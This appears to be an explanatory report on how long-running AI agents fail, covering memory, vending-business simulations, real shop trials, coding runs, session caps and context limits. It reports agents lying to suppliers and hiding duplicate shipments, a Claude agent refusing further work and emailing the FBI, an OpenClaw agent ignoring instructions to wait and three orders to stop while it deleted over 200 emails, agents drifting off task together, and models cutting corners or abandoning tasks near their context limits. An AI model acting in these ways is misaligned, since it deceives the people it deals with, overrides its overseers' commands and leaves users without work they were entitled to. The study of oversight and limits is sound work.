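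These tasks were separate, so memory helped but was not essential. When later sessions depend on information from earlier ones, an agent without a record must gather it again or guess. *MemoryArena* (2026) tests this with 4,850 linked subtasks and reports low success rates even for leading memory methods. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran two parts of this benchmark with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Every type of memory it compared scored between 2.6% and 4.0% on planning group trips, so the model itself may have been the main obstacle.

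### Correcting and deleting entries

Researchers have paid more attention to adding memories than to removing them. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent memory or other lasting state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 88 with auditing its use, 66 with forgetting and 27 with rolling back to an earlier state. None measured how successfully an agent recovered from a corrupted memory or what resources the recovery took.

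The survey does not cover the whole field, but its search deliberately favoured work on control and recovery, so the gap is unlikely to come from missed work on those subjects. The gap is also narrowing, as the share of works that covered auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

Deleting information from an agent's memory is difficult because the information spreads to other stored data. *PLACEMEM* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that stores an old refund policy and later receives a corrected one. Replacing the old policy doesn't update the summaries and cached data that the system made from it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking copies, summaries and derived rules separately.

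A deletion test also needs a control. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends confirming before the deletion that the agent can retrieve the information. Otherwise, a failure to retrieve it afterwards may only mean that the question was badly chosen.

### Testing the possible limits

The simplest limit is a cap on the size of the memory. A larger store gives the agent more to confuse or misuse, and Xiong and colleagues' health-records agent did best with only 248 records. But it did much worse with its original 100, so the quality of the records mattered more than their number. Very small memories can also do harm. When GPT-5.2 answered moral questions, Mem0 added an average of 1.3 memories and 47 tokens, which no practical size limit would have excluded.

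An age limit has a similar weakness, because a user's allergy may still be relevant after ten years while a vendor approval can be out of date within a day. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, preferring recent entries was no better than keeping everything. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes gradually reducing an entry's weight as more turns or hours pass since the agent last retrieved it successfully. This clears out unused entries, but a wrong entry that the agent uses every day might never expire. Expiry dates make more sense for information with a known end, such as temporary permission to use an account.

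Limiting where entries can come from is more useful against untrusted content. The survey of memory security recommends that every entry have an authenticated source and pass a check before the system stores it. This could stop a web page's claim from entering the memory as if the user had approved it. It wouldn't have prevented the unsafe payments in Liang and colleagues' experiment, because the agent itself wrote the notes that led to them, after a genuine request from its user.

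Reviewing the memory after a set number of sessions would catch some of these notes, but an agent can change between reviews. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent was stable for 50 rounds, then changed within the next ten. If its next review had been due at round 100, it could have kept using the wrong lesson for about 40 rounds. A background process can also rewrite the memory without any new session. A better trigger for review would be an important change to the memory, such as a new entry that affects what the agent may do without asking.

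Reading the notes is not enough either. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, judges' ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely. Testing the agent with its memory loaded gives the most direct evidence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method, which can serve as a model, saves a copy of the memory, runs a fixed set of requests with and without it, and prevents the tests from changing it. The requests should cover more than the subjects in the notes, since a note about deleting files can affect how the agent handles a payment.

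Even if an agent handles 100 independent requests in such a test without a failure, its true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure. The result also applies only to the memory that the tester saved, and repeating the full test after every new note would take a lot of work.

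Checking memory each time the agent uses it could cover the time between tests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved entries before the model responds. It caught 97.0% and 98.4% of violations in two sets of new requests, though these figures don't count false alarms. If the monitor detects a risk, the harness can remove the suspect entries, run the task without memory or ask for verification.

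### Why memory has no single scale

Hours and steps can be counted, even if they can be poor predictors of failure, but it isn't clear what to count in an agent's memory. A hundred notes about code formatting may have no effect on a payment task, while one sentence about skipping confirmation may change the outcome. Deleting an entry can make the agent safer if the entry was wrong, or more dangerous if it was a warning.

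The effect also depends on which model reads the memory and on how entries combine. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent with two correct records of severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000. Its memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Counting entries, tokens or days would not have revealed the problem.

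An operating envelope can therefore set separate limits on memory, such as which sources it accepts and when permissions expire. It also has to identify the tested version of the memory, because an agent whose memory has since changed is no longer the agent that passed, even if the model and harness are the same.

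## Long-running agents in simulations and in use

Experimenters can change an agent's step count, context or memory one at a time. In a shop or a coding project that runs for weeks, all of them change together, and the operators often replace the model or the harness as well. Records of such runs are therefore weak evidence about causes, but they show which failures occur over long periods and what people do about them.

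### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested whether agents could run a very simple business for months. The two founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Their agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It had to find wholesalers, order stock by email, set prices and tell a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash.

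A run lasted up to 2,000 messages but ended early if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time and about 25 million tokens. At each step, the model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes in three kinds of database. Each model did five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours. The scores below count cash and unsold stock.

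| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at the end (day 67) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The same agent's results varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more than the human on average, but in one run it sold nothing. Its shortest run ended after about 18 simulated days, so the average of 102 days until sales stopped is a poor guide to how long any one run would last.

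Many of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake, in which the agent tried to stock the machine before a delivery had arrived. A supplier would confirm an order and give an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent would tell its assistant to stock the machine, and the assistant would report an error because the goods were not there yet. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem, but the agent often concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

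In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business. When it found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it emailed the FBI about a "cyber financial crime" and refused to continue. In another run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Recovery was rare but possible. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced early on that its business had failed, but more than 800 messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

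Session length had little to do with the original mistake in these runs, but it mattered afterwards because the agent kept adding its mistaken conclusions to the history it was working from, much as in the self-conditioning experiments. A fresh context might have helped, but Backlund and Petersson did not test resets. A simple alarm triggered by several days without sales would also have caught many of the failures, however long the agent had been running.

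### Did the breakdowns follow a full context?

Backlund and Petersson also compared the day on which each model stopped selling with the day on which its 30,000-token window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation was only 0.167. This low figure is due to one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days on average and filled its window after 111. Without it, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81.

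The higher correlation would not show that a full window causes failure either. A model that does little each simulated day will take more days to fill its window and to reach most other points in a run, so the two dates would tend to be correlated anyway.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled and its input stopped growing, and o3-mini for 34. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. Growing input therefore can't be the only cause of the breakdowns, which is also the conclusion in the paper's main text.

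The abstract also suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. This is harder to defend, because the harness drops old messages once the window is full. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, so lost information could have contributed. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini did worse when the harness kept more of its history, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the test used only that one small model and five runs per setting. Results from a 30,000-token window also cannot show what happens when an agent has several hundred thousand tokens in its context.

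### A full year with late-2026 models

The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, with automatic trimming, so even this long test uses far less context than current models allow.

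The scores below are averages of several runs. They come from Andon Labs' leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), except those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Model | Balance after one simulated year (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
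| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

In the 2025 test, every model used its tools less as time went on. In the new version, Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. A cap on simulated days or messages would therefore have reduced the best models' income without preventing a late collapse. The new version also has better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement is not due to the models alone.

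An agent can work steadily and still perform poorly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times the best model's balance. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lost track of its task. *AutoVend* (2026), another business simulation, points out that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

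According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test, recalled details from the original paper and suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were staged. It placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices and paid about 40% more than others for the same goods. It also had trouble keeping track of things, and Andon Labs considered its caution only part of the explanation for its score. The score therefore reflects several problems, and only one of them resembles a decline over a long session.

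The balance also leaves out how the agent earned the money. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 all lied to suppliers. On day 6 of one run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was already paying prices that its current supplier had refused to offer. Other examples come from days 200 and 303, so agents lied early as well as late in the year, but the examples are too few to establish whether lying became more common. Grok 4.7 also recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which could make the behaviour persist even after a reset.

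### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar job in the real world with Project Vend. In the first phase, in early 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. This phase lasted one month, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI's Operational Failures*. Claudius invented a payment account, sold tungsten cubes at a loss and lost money overall.

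On 1 April, Claudius insisted that it could deliver products in person, wearing a blazer, and sent panicked messages to the building's security staff. It later returned to normal. The episode came after weeks of operation, but one episode in one run isn't enough to tell whether the cause was how long Claudius had been running or something it had read that day. Most of its commercial mistakes happened because it gave in too easily to customers who wanted discounts.

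Other early deployments had similar trouble. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. Futurism describes a kiosk in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom where two agents, one acting as chief executive, started with $1,000. They bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

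The second phase of Project Vend went better, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic upgraded the model and gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers. Claudius also got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which The Decoder describes as responsible for setting business goals and approving strategies. The project expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London.

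A chart of these profits by date trends upward, but it can't show whether an unchanged agent would have improved, declined or stayed the same. Anthropic's *Project Vend* says there was no clean break between the two phases, because the company kept changing the architecture throughout. By its last month, Claudius was running on a different model, with different tools and more shops. The chart also combines the profits from all the locations.

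Supervision by another agent also had limits. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and its supervising agent, Seymour Cash, had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Two agents that talk only to each other can drift off task together, so a second agent is a less independent check if it shares the first agent's conversation.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that within a year the project had grown into AI-run stores and cafes. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and try to make real profits. In early figures, eight of them had made 11 sales in total and lost between $18 and $503 each. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results are weak evidence of whether the agents will cope over several months.

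AI Village, which the non-profit Sage launched in April 2025, is a longer public record of agents at work. Several models, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work on a common goal for a few hours a day. In the first month, they raised about $2,000 for charity. The organisers change the goal every few weeks and bring in new models as companies release them, so the project doesn't track one agent doing the same work over time either.

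### Coding projects that last for days

Coding projects have produced the longest runs with useful results, but a long project does not require a long session. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic described a project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in which sixteen agents worked for about two weeks to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a computer. The compiler had about 100,000 lines of code and could build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

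The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000, or roughly $10 per session. Each agent repeatedly started with a fresh context, picked a task, finished it and handed over through files in the shared code. The project shows that a team of agents can make progress for two weeks with frequent resets, but it doesn't show that one session can safely last that long.

Even with the resets, new features and repairs often broke working parts of the compiler towards the end of the project. By then the code was large and complicated, which would have made the work harder for a fresh agent too. The compiler also still relied on existing tools for some jobs, and its output was inefficient.

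Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported a similar experience in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Its agents worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Some agents planned the work, others carried it out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor found that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift and tunnel vision. This is practical evidence for resets, but Cursor published no comparison with an identical team that kept its old contexts.

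Both companies chose work that suits long runs. Compilers and browsers have published standards, plenty of existing tests and finished products to compare them with, so agents can find many of their own mistakes. Agents drafting contracts for two weeks would have far fewer ways to discover that they had gone wrong on the first day. Builders are also more likely to write about an ambitious run that produced something than about one they abandoned after an hour.

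Long-lived agents can be expensive even when the work goes well. Rulestack's *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (November 2026) describes a single prompt that kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion of those tokens, about two thirds, averaging 106 million each. Each step costs more when the context is long, so an operator may want to reset such helpers to save money, whether or not they make more mistakes with age.

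### How long people let Claude Code work

Most ordinary use is far shorter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. This period, called a turn in the study, can include many model calls and tools. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a rapid influx of users and a return from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work may explain the fall.

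The earlier rise was gradual and did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. The company's internal data also support this. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the models, the product and the users' skills all changed over those months, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

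People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Claude also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These pauses are a check triggered by the agent's uncertainty instead of by elapsed time. They help only when the agent notices that it is unsure, and the vending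 agents that misread their deliveries did not.

None of this shows that a 45-minute turn is as safe as a one-minute turn. People interrupt agents that are visibly failing, so the turns that last 45 minutes are disproportionately ones where nothing seemed wrong. People also choose which jobs to leave running. Turn length also doesn't measure how long a session has run, since a short turn can come late in a long session, after several compactions.

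Anthropic does not report failure rates by session age. It could not have done so for customers who build their own agents on its models, because it cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions and could study only single tool calls. Claude estimated that 73% of these calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic considers its estimates of human involvement an upper bound.

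Use has continued to grow. In a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that, by August 2026, agents inside the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken half the working week. Many built tools to monitor the agents instead. A rule that a person must review all of an agent's work every hour would also quickly demand more attention than people have.

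### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent ignored the instruction to wait and deleted more than 200 emails.

Willison reproduced Yue's account and described the screenshots. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing, and at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03 Yue told it to stop. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it by phone and had to run to the computer.

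Yue said that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the original instruction. This is plausible, since the experiment that copied the case produced deletions only after compaction. But it is her own diagnosis, and she was not certain of the whole cause. Someone suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed one.

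A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after three new orders to stop. The model may have disregarded them, or the harness may not have passed them on while the model was working. A reminder of the rules would help only with the first problem. The second requires a stop button that works outside the conversation.

The case appears in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* and in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), but both describe what Yue reported, so they don't independently confirm the cause. They also can't show how often this happens, because people seldom report an agent that tidied a large inbox correctly.

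Even so, the case shows how a good record can be misleading. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, which by Yue's account never caused the problem. Anyone counting days of safe operation would have had reason to trust it, but those weeks had not tested it on an inbox as large as the real one. A limit on running time would not have caught the change, but a rule that the agent may only read, not delete, after its first compaction would have.

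Afterwards, as 3DTested reports, the agent edited its memory file, which compaction leaves intact.

### Chatbots in long conversations

The clearest case of a company limiting session length because it no longer trusted a model's behaviour is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was not an agent. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft opened it to testers, people published long conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love for the user. Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from its intended tone. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and it sometimes adopted the user's tone.

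On 17 February 2023, Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing cleared the context and the user had to start a new topic. The user could continue this way until reaching the daily cap.

Microsoft justified the five-turn cap partly on the grounds that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. The cap was also well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had described problems, so it left a margin with little inconvenience to most users. A similarly low cap on an agent that needs 200 steps for an ordinary job would stop it before it finished.

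Many users asked for longer conversations, and four days later Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. By June it had raised them in stages to 30 and 300, allowing sessions twice as long as those that had caused concern in February. Microsoft had changed the system in the meantime, but its announcements did not include failure rates by turn, so outsiders could not tell how much safer turn 30 had become.

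OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025 on the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

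This is first-hand evidence that long sessions can weaken trained safeguards as well as adherence to instructions in the context. But OpenAI did not say how often the problem occurred or how long a conversation had to be before it began. A long conversation about suicide also differs from a long coding session, because the user's distress and repeated requests may put growing pressure on the model.

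OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards for long conversations, and did not impose a cap like Microsoft's. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest model was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so comparing the figure with results from ordinary short chats would not show how much of the decline remained.

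## Setting and enforcing a limit

Microsoft based its five-turn cap on Bing partly on how many turns most people needed. Most limits on today's agents are instead meant to stop a runaway program from spending money. The same software can enforce a limit based on reliability, but the company using the agent has to work out what that limit should be.

### Limits in current products

Developer kits often limit a run by counting turns. In OpenAI's kit, a run that exceeds its maximum number of turns ends with an error, and Tessl's copy of the reference documentation lists a default of 10. Anthropic recommends a spending limit for agents that use its own kit in production. A cap of 10 turns would interrupt many ordinary jobs. Anthropic notes that a request to restructure a login module and update its tests can involve dozens of tool calls over many turns. A default shared by all agents also can't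 reflect how often a particular agent fails.

The data platform Narrative says its cap protects against endless tool calls and limits cost. Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes software that calculates a turn limit from the task's complexity, the model's speed and the time allowed. A faster model gets more turns because it can fit more into the same time. If errors depend on the number of steps, this gives a faster model more chances to fail without any evidence that it is more reliable.

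Anthropic's hosted agents can also have a spending cap. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) set a cap of 10 cents for an agent asked to research and write a brief on a software market. The agent paused after 11 tool calls and 13.7 seconds of activity. It had spent 12 cents, exceeding the cap because the platform enforces it only between calls to the model. The agent's files and conversation stayed intact. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from the same point and finished at a total cost of $1.83.

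This works well for controlling costs, but it wouldn't be enough for a limit on trust. Nobody had to review the work before it resumed, and the agent kept the same context. In Anthropic's developer kit, the turn count also resets when the agent takes up a queued message, although the spending total carries over. An agent with a cap of 50 turns could therefore run for several hundred in one session. One turn can also contain many steps. In Avilla's run, a single script launched ten web searches.

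Some developers limit context as well. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for teams of coding agents, recommends an alert at 70% of the context window. It reports that one agent with 180,000 tokens in its context began inventing functions that didn't exist in the code. The alert would come before that point, at 140,000 tokens, in the 200,000-token window that *SPOQ* assumes, but not until 700,000 in a million-token window.

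In *MatClaw*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) set a fixed limit rather than a percentage of the context window. Their agent runs materials simulations over several days, and they cap its context at 200,000 tokens even on models with an advertised window of a million. They based the cap on published studies of long contexts and their own tests of finding several facts in a long text. That is a better basis than a percentage of the window, but it doesn't show how often the agent fails at the simulation work itself.

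MatClaw keeps working when it reaches the cap. It leaves the newest messages intact, shortens somewhat older tool results to their beginning and end, and replaces still older ones with placeholders. It removes the oldest messages but always keeps the general instructions and the original task. The full history stays on disk, with a one-line summary of each step, so the agent can look up a file path or setting that is no longer in its context.

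Developers now have less financial reason to choose such a cap. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* lists the same per-token price for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. The larger request still costs about 100 times as much in total, but Anthropic adds no extra charge for going past 200,000 tokens.

Some laws require chatbots to remind people to take breaks, but their purpose is to protect the user, and they apply regardless of how reliable the chatbot is. California, for example, requires companion chatbots to give users known to be minors a reminder at least every three hours.

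### Choosing what to count

To set a limit based on reliability, a company must first find out which measure predicts failure. Suppose it has an agent that moves customer records from an old database to a new one. For every test run, the harness can log the clock time, steps, context fill, number of compactions, memory version and where the first error occurred. The company also needs runs that separate these measures, such as a short job with irrelevant text added.

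A further test can show whether the agent's history is causing the errors. Anthropic's developer kit can fork a session, which creates a second branch without changing the original. The company could save the agent and a copy of both databases at step 150, then let one branch continue with its full history for 50 steps while a fresh session does the same steps from a handover note. If both fail equally often, those steps are probably difficult in themselves, and a reset won't help. If the fresh session fails less often, the old context was probably part of the problem.

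The tests have to use the same harness that the agent will have at work. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of compacting the context on 90 questions about US government finances. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the harness decided when to compact, and 56% when the model decided when to compact and what to summarize. The difference shrank with larger budgets, and Claude Opus 5.5 did worse at small budgets when it controlled compaction.

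Devoto and colleagues used small budgets to imitate longer tasks. This is much cheaper than running an agent for days, but they caution that it does not reproduce every aspect of long tasks. The method is useful for finding problems early but less suitable for setting the final limit.

The agent should also have a copy of its working memory during the tests. Hsu and colleagues want each test record to identify the model version, harness, tools, access rights and operating environment. They also recommend that tests include tool failures, conflicting instructions, outdated data and delayed handovers. The company should use the same mix of these problems at every session length so that it doesn't mistake the effect of harder cases for the effect of length.

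The company should also decide before the tests begin what counts as a failure and how many failures it can tolerate. Hsu and colleagues recommend setting all minimum results in advance. Otherwise, someone who sees a failure rate of 2.8% may then decide that 3% was acceptable. Different failures need different tolerances. The company might accept a misspelled address in 2% of sessions if a nightly comparison of the databases would find it, but not the deletion of a customer's account. Hsu and colleagues would let one failed safety requirement block approval, however good the average performance.

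### From 300 runs to a step limit

In this invented example, the company runs the agent 300 times at each of three session lengths. The company will tolerate failure in at most 2% of sessions.

| Steps per run | Failures in 300 runs | Observed failure rate | Upper bound (one-sided, 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% |

The observed rate could be low by luck, so the company uses the upper bound. For the 50-step runs, this is the failure rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing one failure or none:

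(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%, which is below the tolerance, so the company can allow 50 steps. It can't yet allow 100 because, although the observed rate of 1.3% is low enough, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.0%. More runs might settle the question. With 20 failures in 1,500 runs of 100 steps, the observed rate would be the same, but the upper bound would fall to about 1.9%.

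If no run fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is given by (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of runs. It takes about 300 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 1%.

The results also suggest that the risk of failure per step rises as a session goes on. If it were constant, one failure in the 50-step runs would imply about two at 100 steps and four at 200, but the 200-step runs had 20. A single failure is a weak basis for this comparison, but the full set of 25 failures also suggests a rising risk. With a constant risk, they would be spread roughly in proportion to the number of steps, with about 14 in the longest runs, and the chance of 20 or more there would be only about 1.5%. These figures don't show whether the later steps were harder, which the forked sessions can help to answer.

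The tolerance also has to apply to the right amount of work, which may be a whole job rather than one session. A 200-step job would need four 50-step sessions. If each session can fail up to 1.6% of the time, the whole job can fail up to about 6% of the time, even with perfect handovers. A company that wants no more than 2% of whole jobs to fail would need stronger evidence that each session is reliable, or a check between sessions.

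These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's real work. The company learns less from thirty attempts at each of ten jobs than from 300 different jobs, because the ten may all be unusually easy. The more session lengths the company tests, the more likely it is that one passes by luck. If it chooses the longest length that passed, it can guard against this by confirming that length with a new set of runs.

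### What happens at the limit

The company then has to choose between a stop, a reset and a check. A reset is a reasonable choice here if the forked sessions show that fresh agents do better. At the observed rates, splitting the 200-step job into four sessions would lower its failure rate from 6.7% to about 1.3% if the handovers caused no failures. The advantage would disappear if each handover caused a failure about 1.8% of the time. If the hazard is constant, a check would be more useful than a reset. A stop makes sense when the next action is irreversible and nobody is available to review it.

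An abrupt cut-off can leave the work in a bad state. When Avilla's agent reached its spending cap, it had made 11 tool calls but had not written a message. A harness can avoid this by starting an orderly exit at an earlier threshold. In the example, the exit could begin at step 42, eight steps before the hard limit of 50. The test runs have to include the exit, since it can go wrong too.

When an agent reaches its limit, it first finishes or undoes its current action, leaving the work in the equivalent of a vehicle's minimal risk condition. If it is halfway through moving a batch of 100 customer records to a new database, it either moves the rest or returns the whole batch to the old one. Meanwhile, the harness prevents it from starting another batch. Anthropic's kit supports this with hooks, pieces of code that can reject a tool call before it runs. Hooks are outside the agent's context,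 so compaction can't remove them.

Next, the harness saves the state of the work and verifies it. A program can count the records in both databases and compare a sample, which is more reliable than the agent's own report. Anthropic found that agents often praised their own work even when it was obviously mediocre. At first, a separate reviewing agent sometimes found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work. The reviewer improved after several rounds of changes to its instructions, but still missed some bugs.

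The harness copies the standing instructions from a stored list into the next session. A handover note should describe what work remains, which approaches failed and any damage that the agent couldn't repair. No note will contain everything, so the full history should remain available outside the context after a reset. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes such a log, which a model can search for the events before a particular action.

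Handing over to a person takes more preparation. Hsu and colleagues propose measuring how long the person takes to respond and then to gain proper control, what information they receive, and what the agent does in the meantime. They also suggest occasionally giving reviewers a proposal that is wrong but harmless, and blocking it before it takes effect. If reviewers keep approving such proposals, their review gives little protection.

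An instruction such as "stop after 50 steps" works only if the agent follows it, so the harness should count the steps and keep one total across queued messages, restarts and resumed sessions. The company should test the limit, for example by giving the agent an endless task and checking that the harness stops it. It can also use access rights that expire, one of the controls Hsu and colleagues list, so that the agent loses access to the database even if the harness fails to stop it. Extending the limit should require new evidence or a review.

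### Models that rush when space runs out

A limit can change an agent's behaviour before the agent reaches it. In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to keep track of its context window. According to Fortune (2025), as the model approached the limit, it began summarizing its work and making quicker decisions. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety, although the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

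According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, giving figures that were oddly precise but wrong. Cognition's fix included turning on the million-token version of the context window. MatClaw's cap may have a similar benefit, because an agent that never uses more than 200,000 tokens of a million-token window stays far from the end of it.

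Anthropic found that compaction alone didn't solve the problem in Sonnet 4.5, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. Its engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with a structured handover. This made the system slower, more complicated and more expensive to run.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied a related behaviour outside agent work, in which models give up because a task seems too long. It tested six models on Towers of Hanoi puzzles that needed up to 4,095 moves and fitted within the models' token limits. Other models then judged which failures involved giving up for this reason. These made up 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66% for DeepSeek R1 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sonnet 4.5's low figure suggests that a model that rarely gives up on a puzzle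 in a single answer can still rush towards the end of a long session.

Models overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24% when they showed this behaviour and underestimated by 19% when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that the overestimates lead models to give up. But the researchers asked for the estimates after each answer, so a model that had already complained about the length may have given a figure to match. They also trained a model on correct solutions without such complaints, which reduced the behaviour by more than half. This suggests that developers can train much of it away.

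Newer models differ in how they respond to context limits. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely stopped wrapping up early. In November, Devoto and colleagues gave four later models a context budget of 64,000 tokens and a warning when it was running out. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly compacted their context and continued, while Claude Opus 5.5 usually returned an answer instead.

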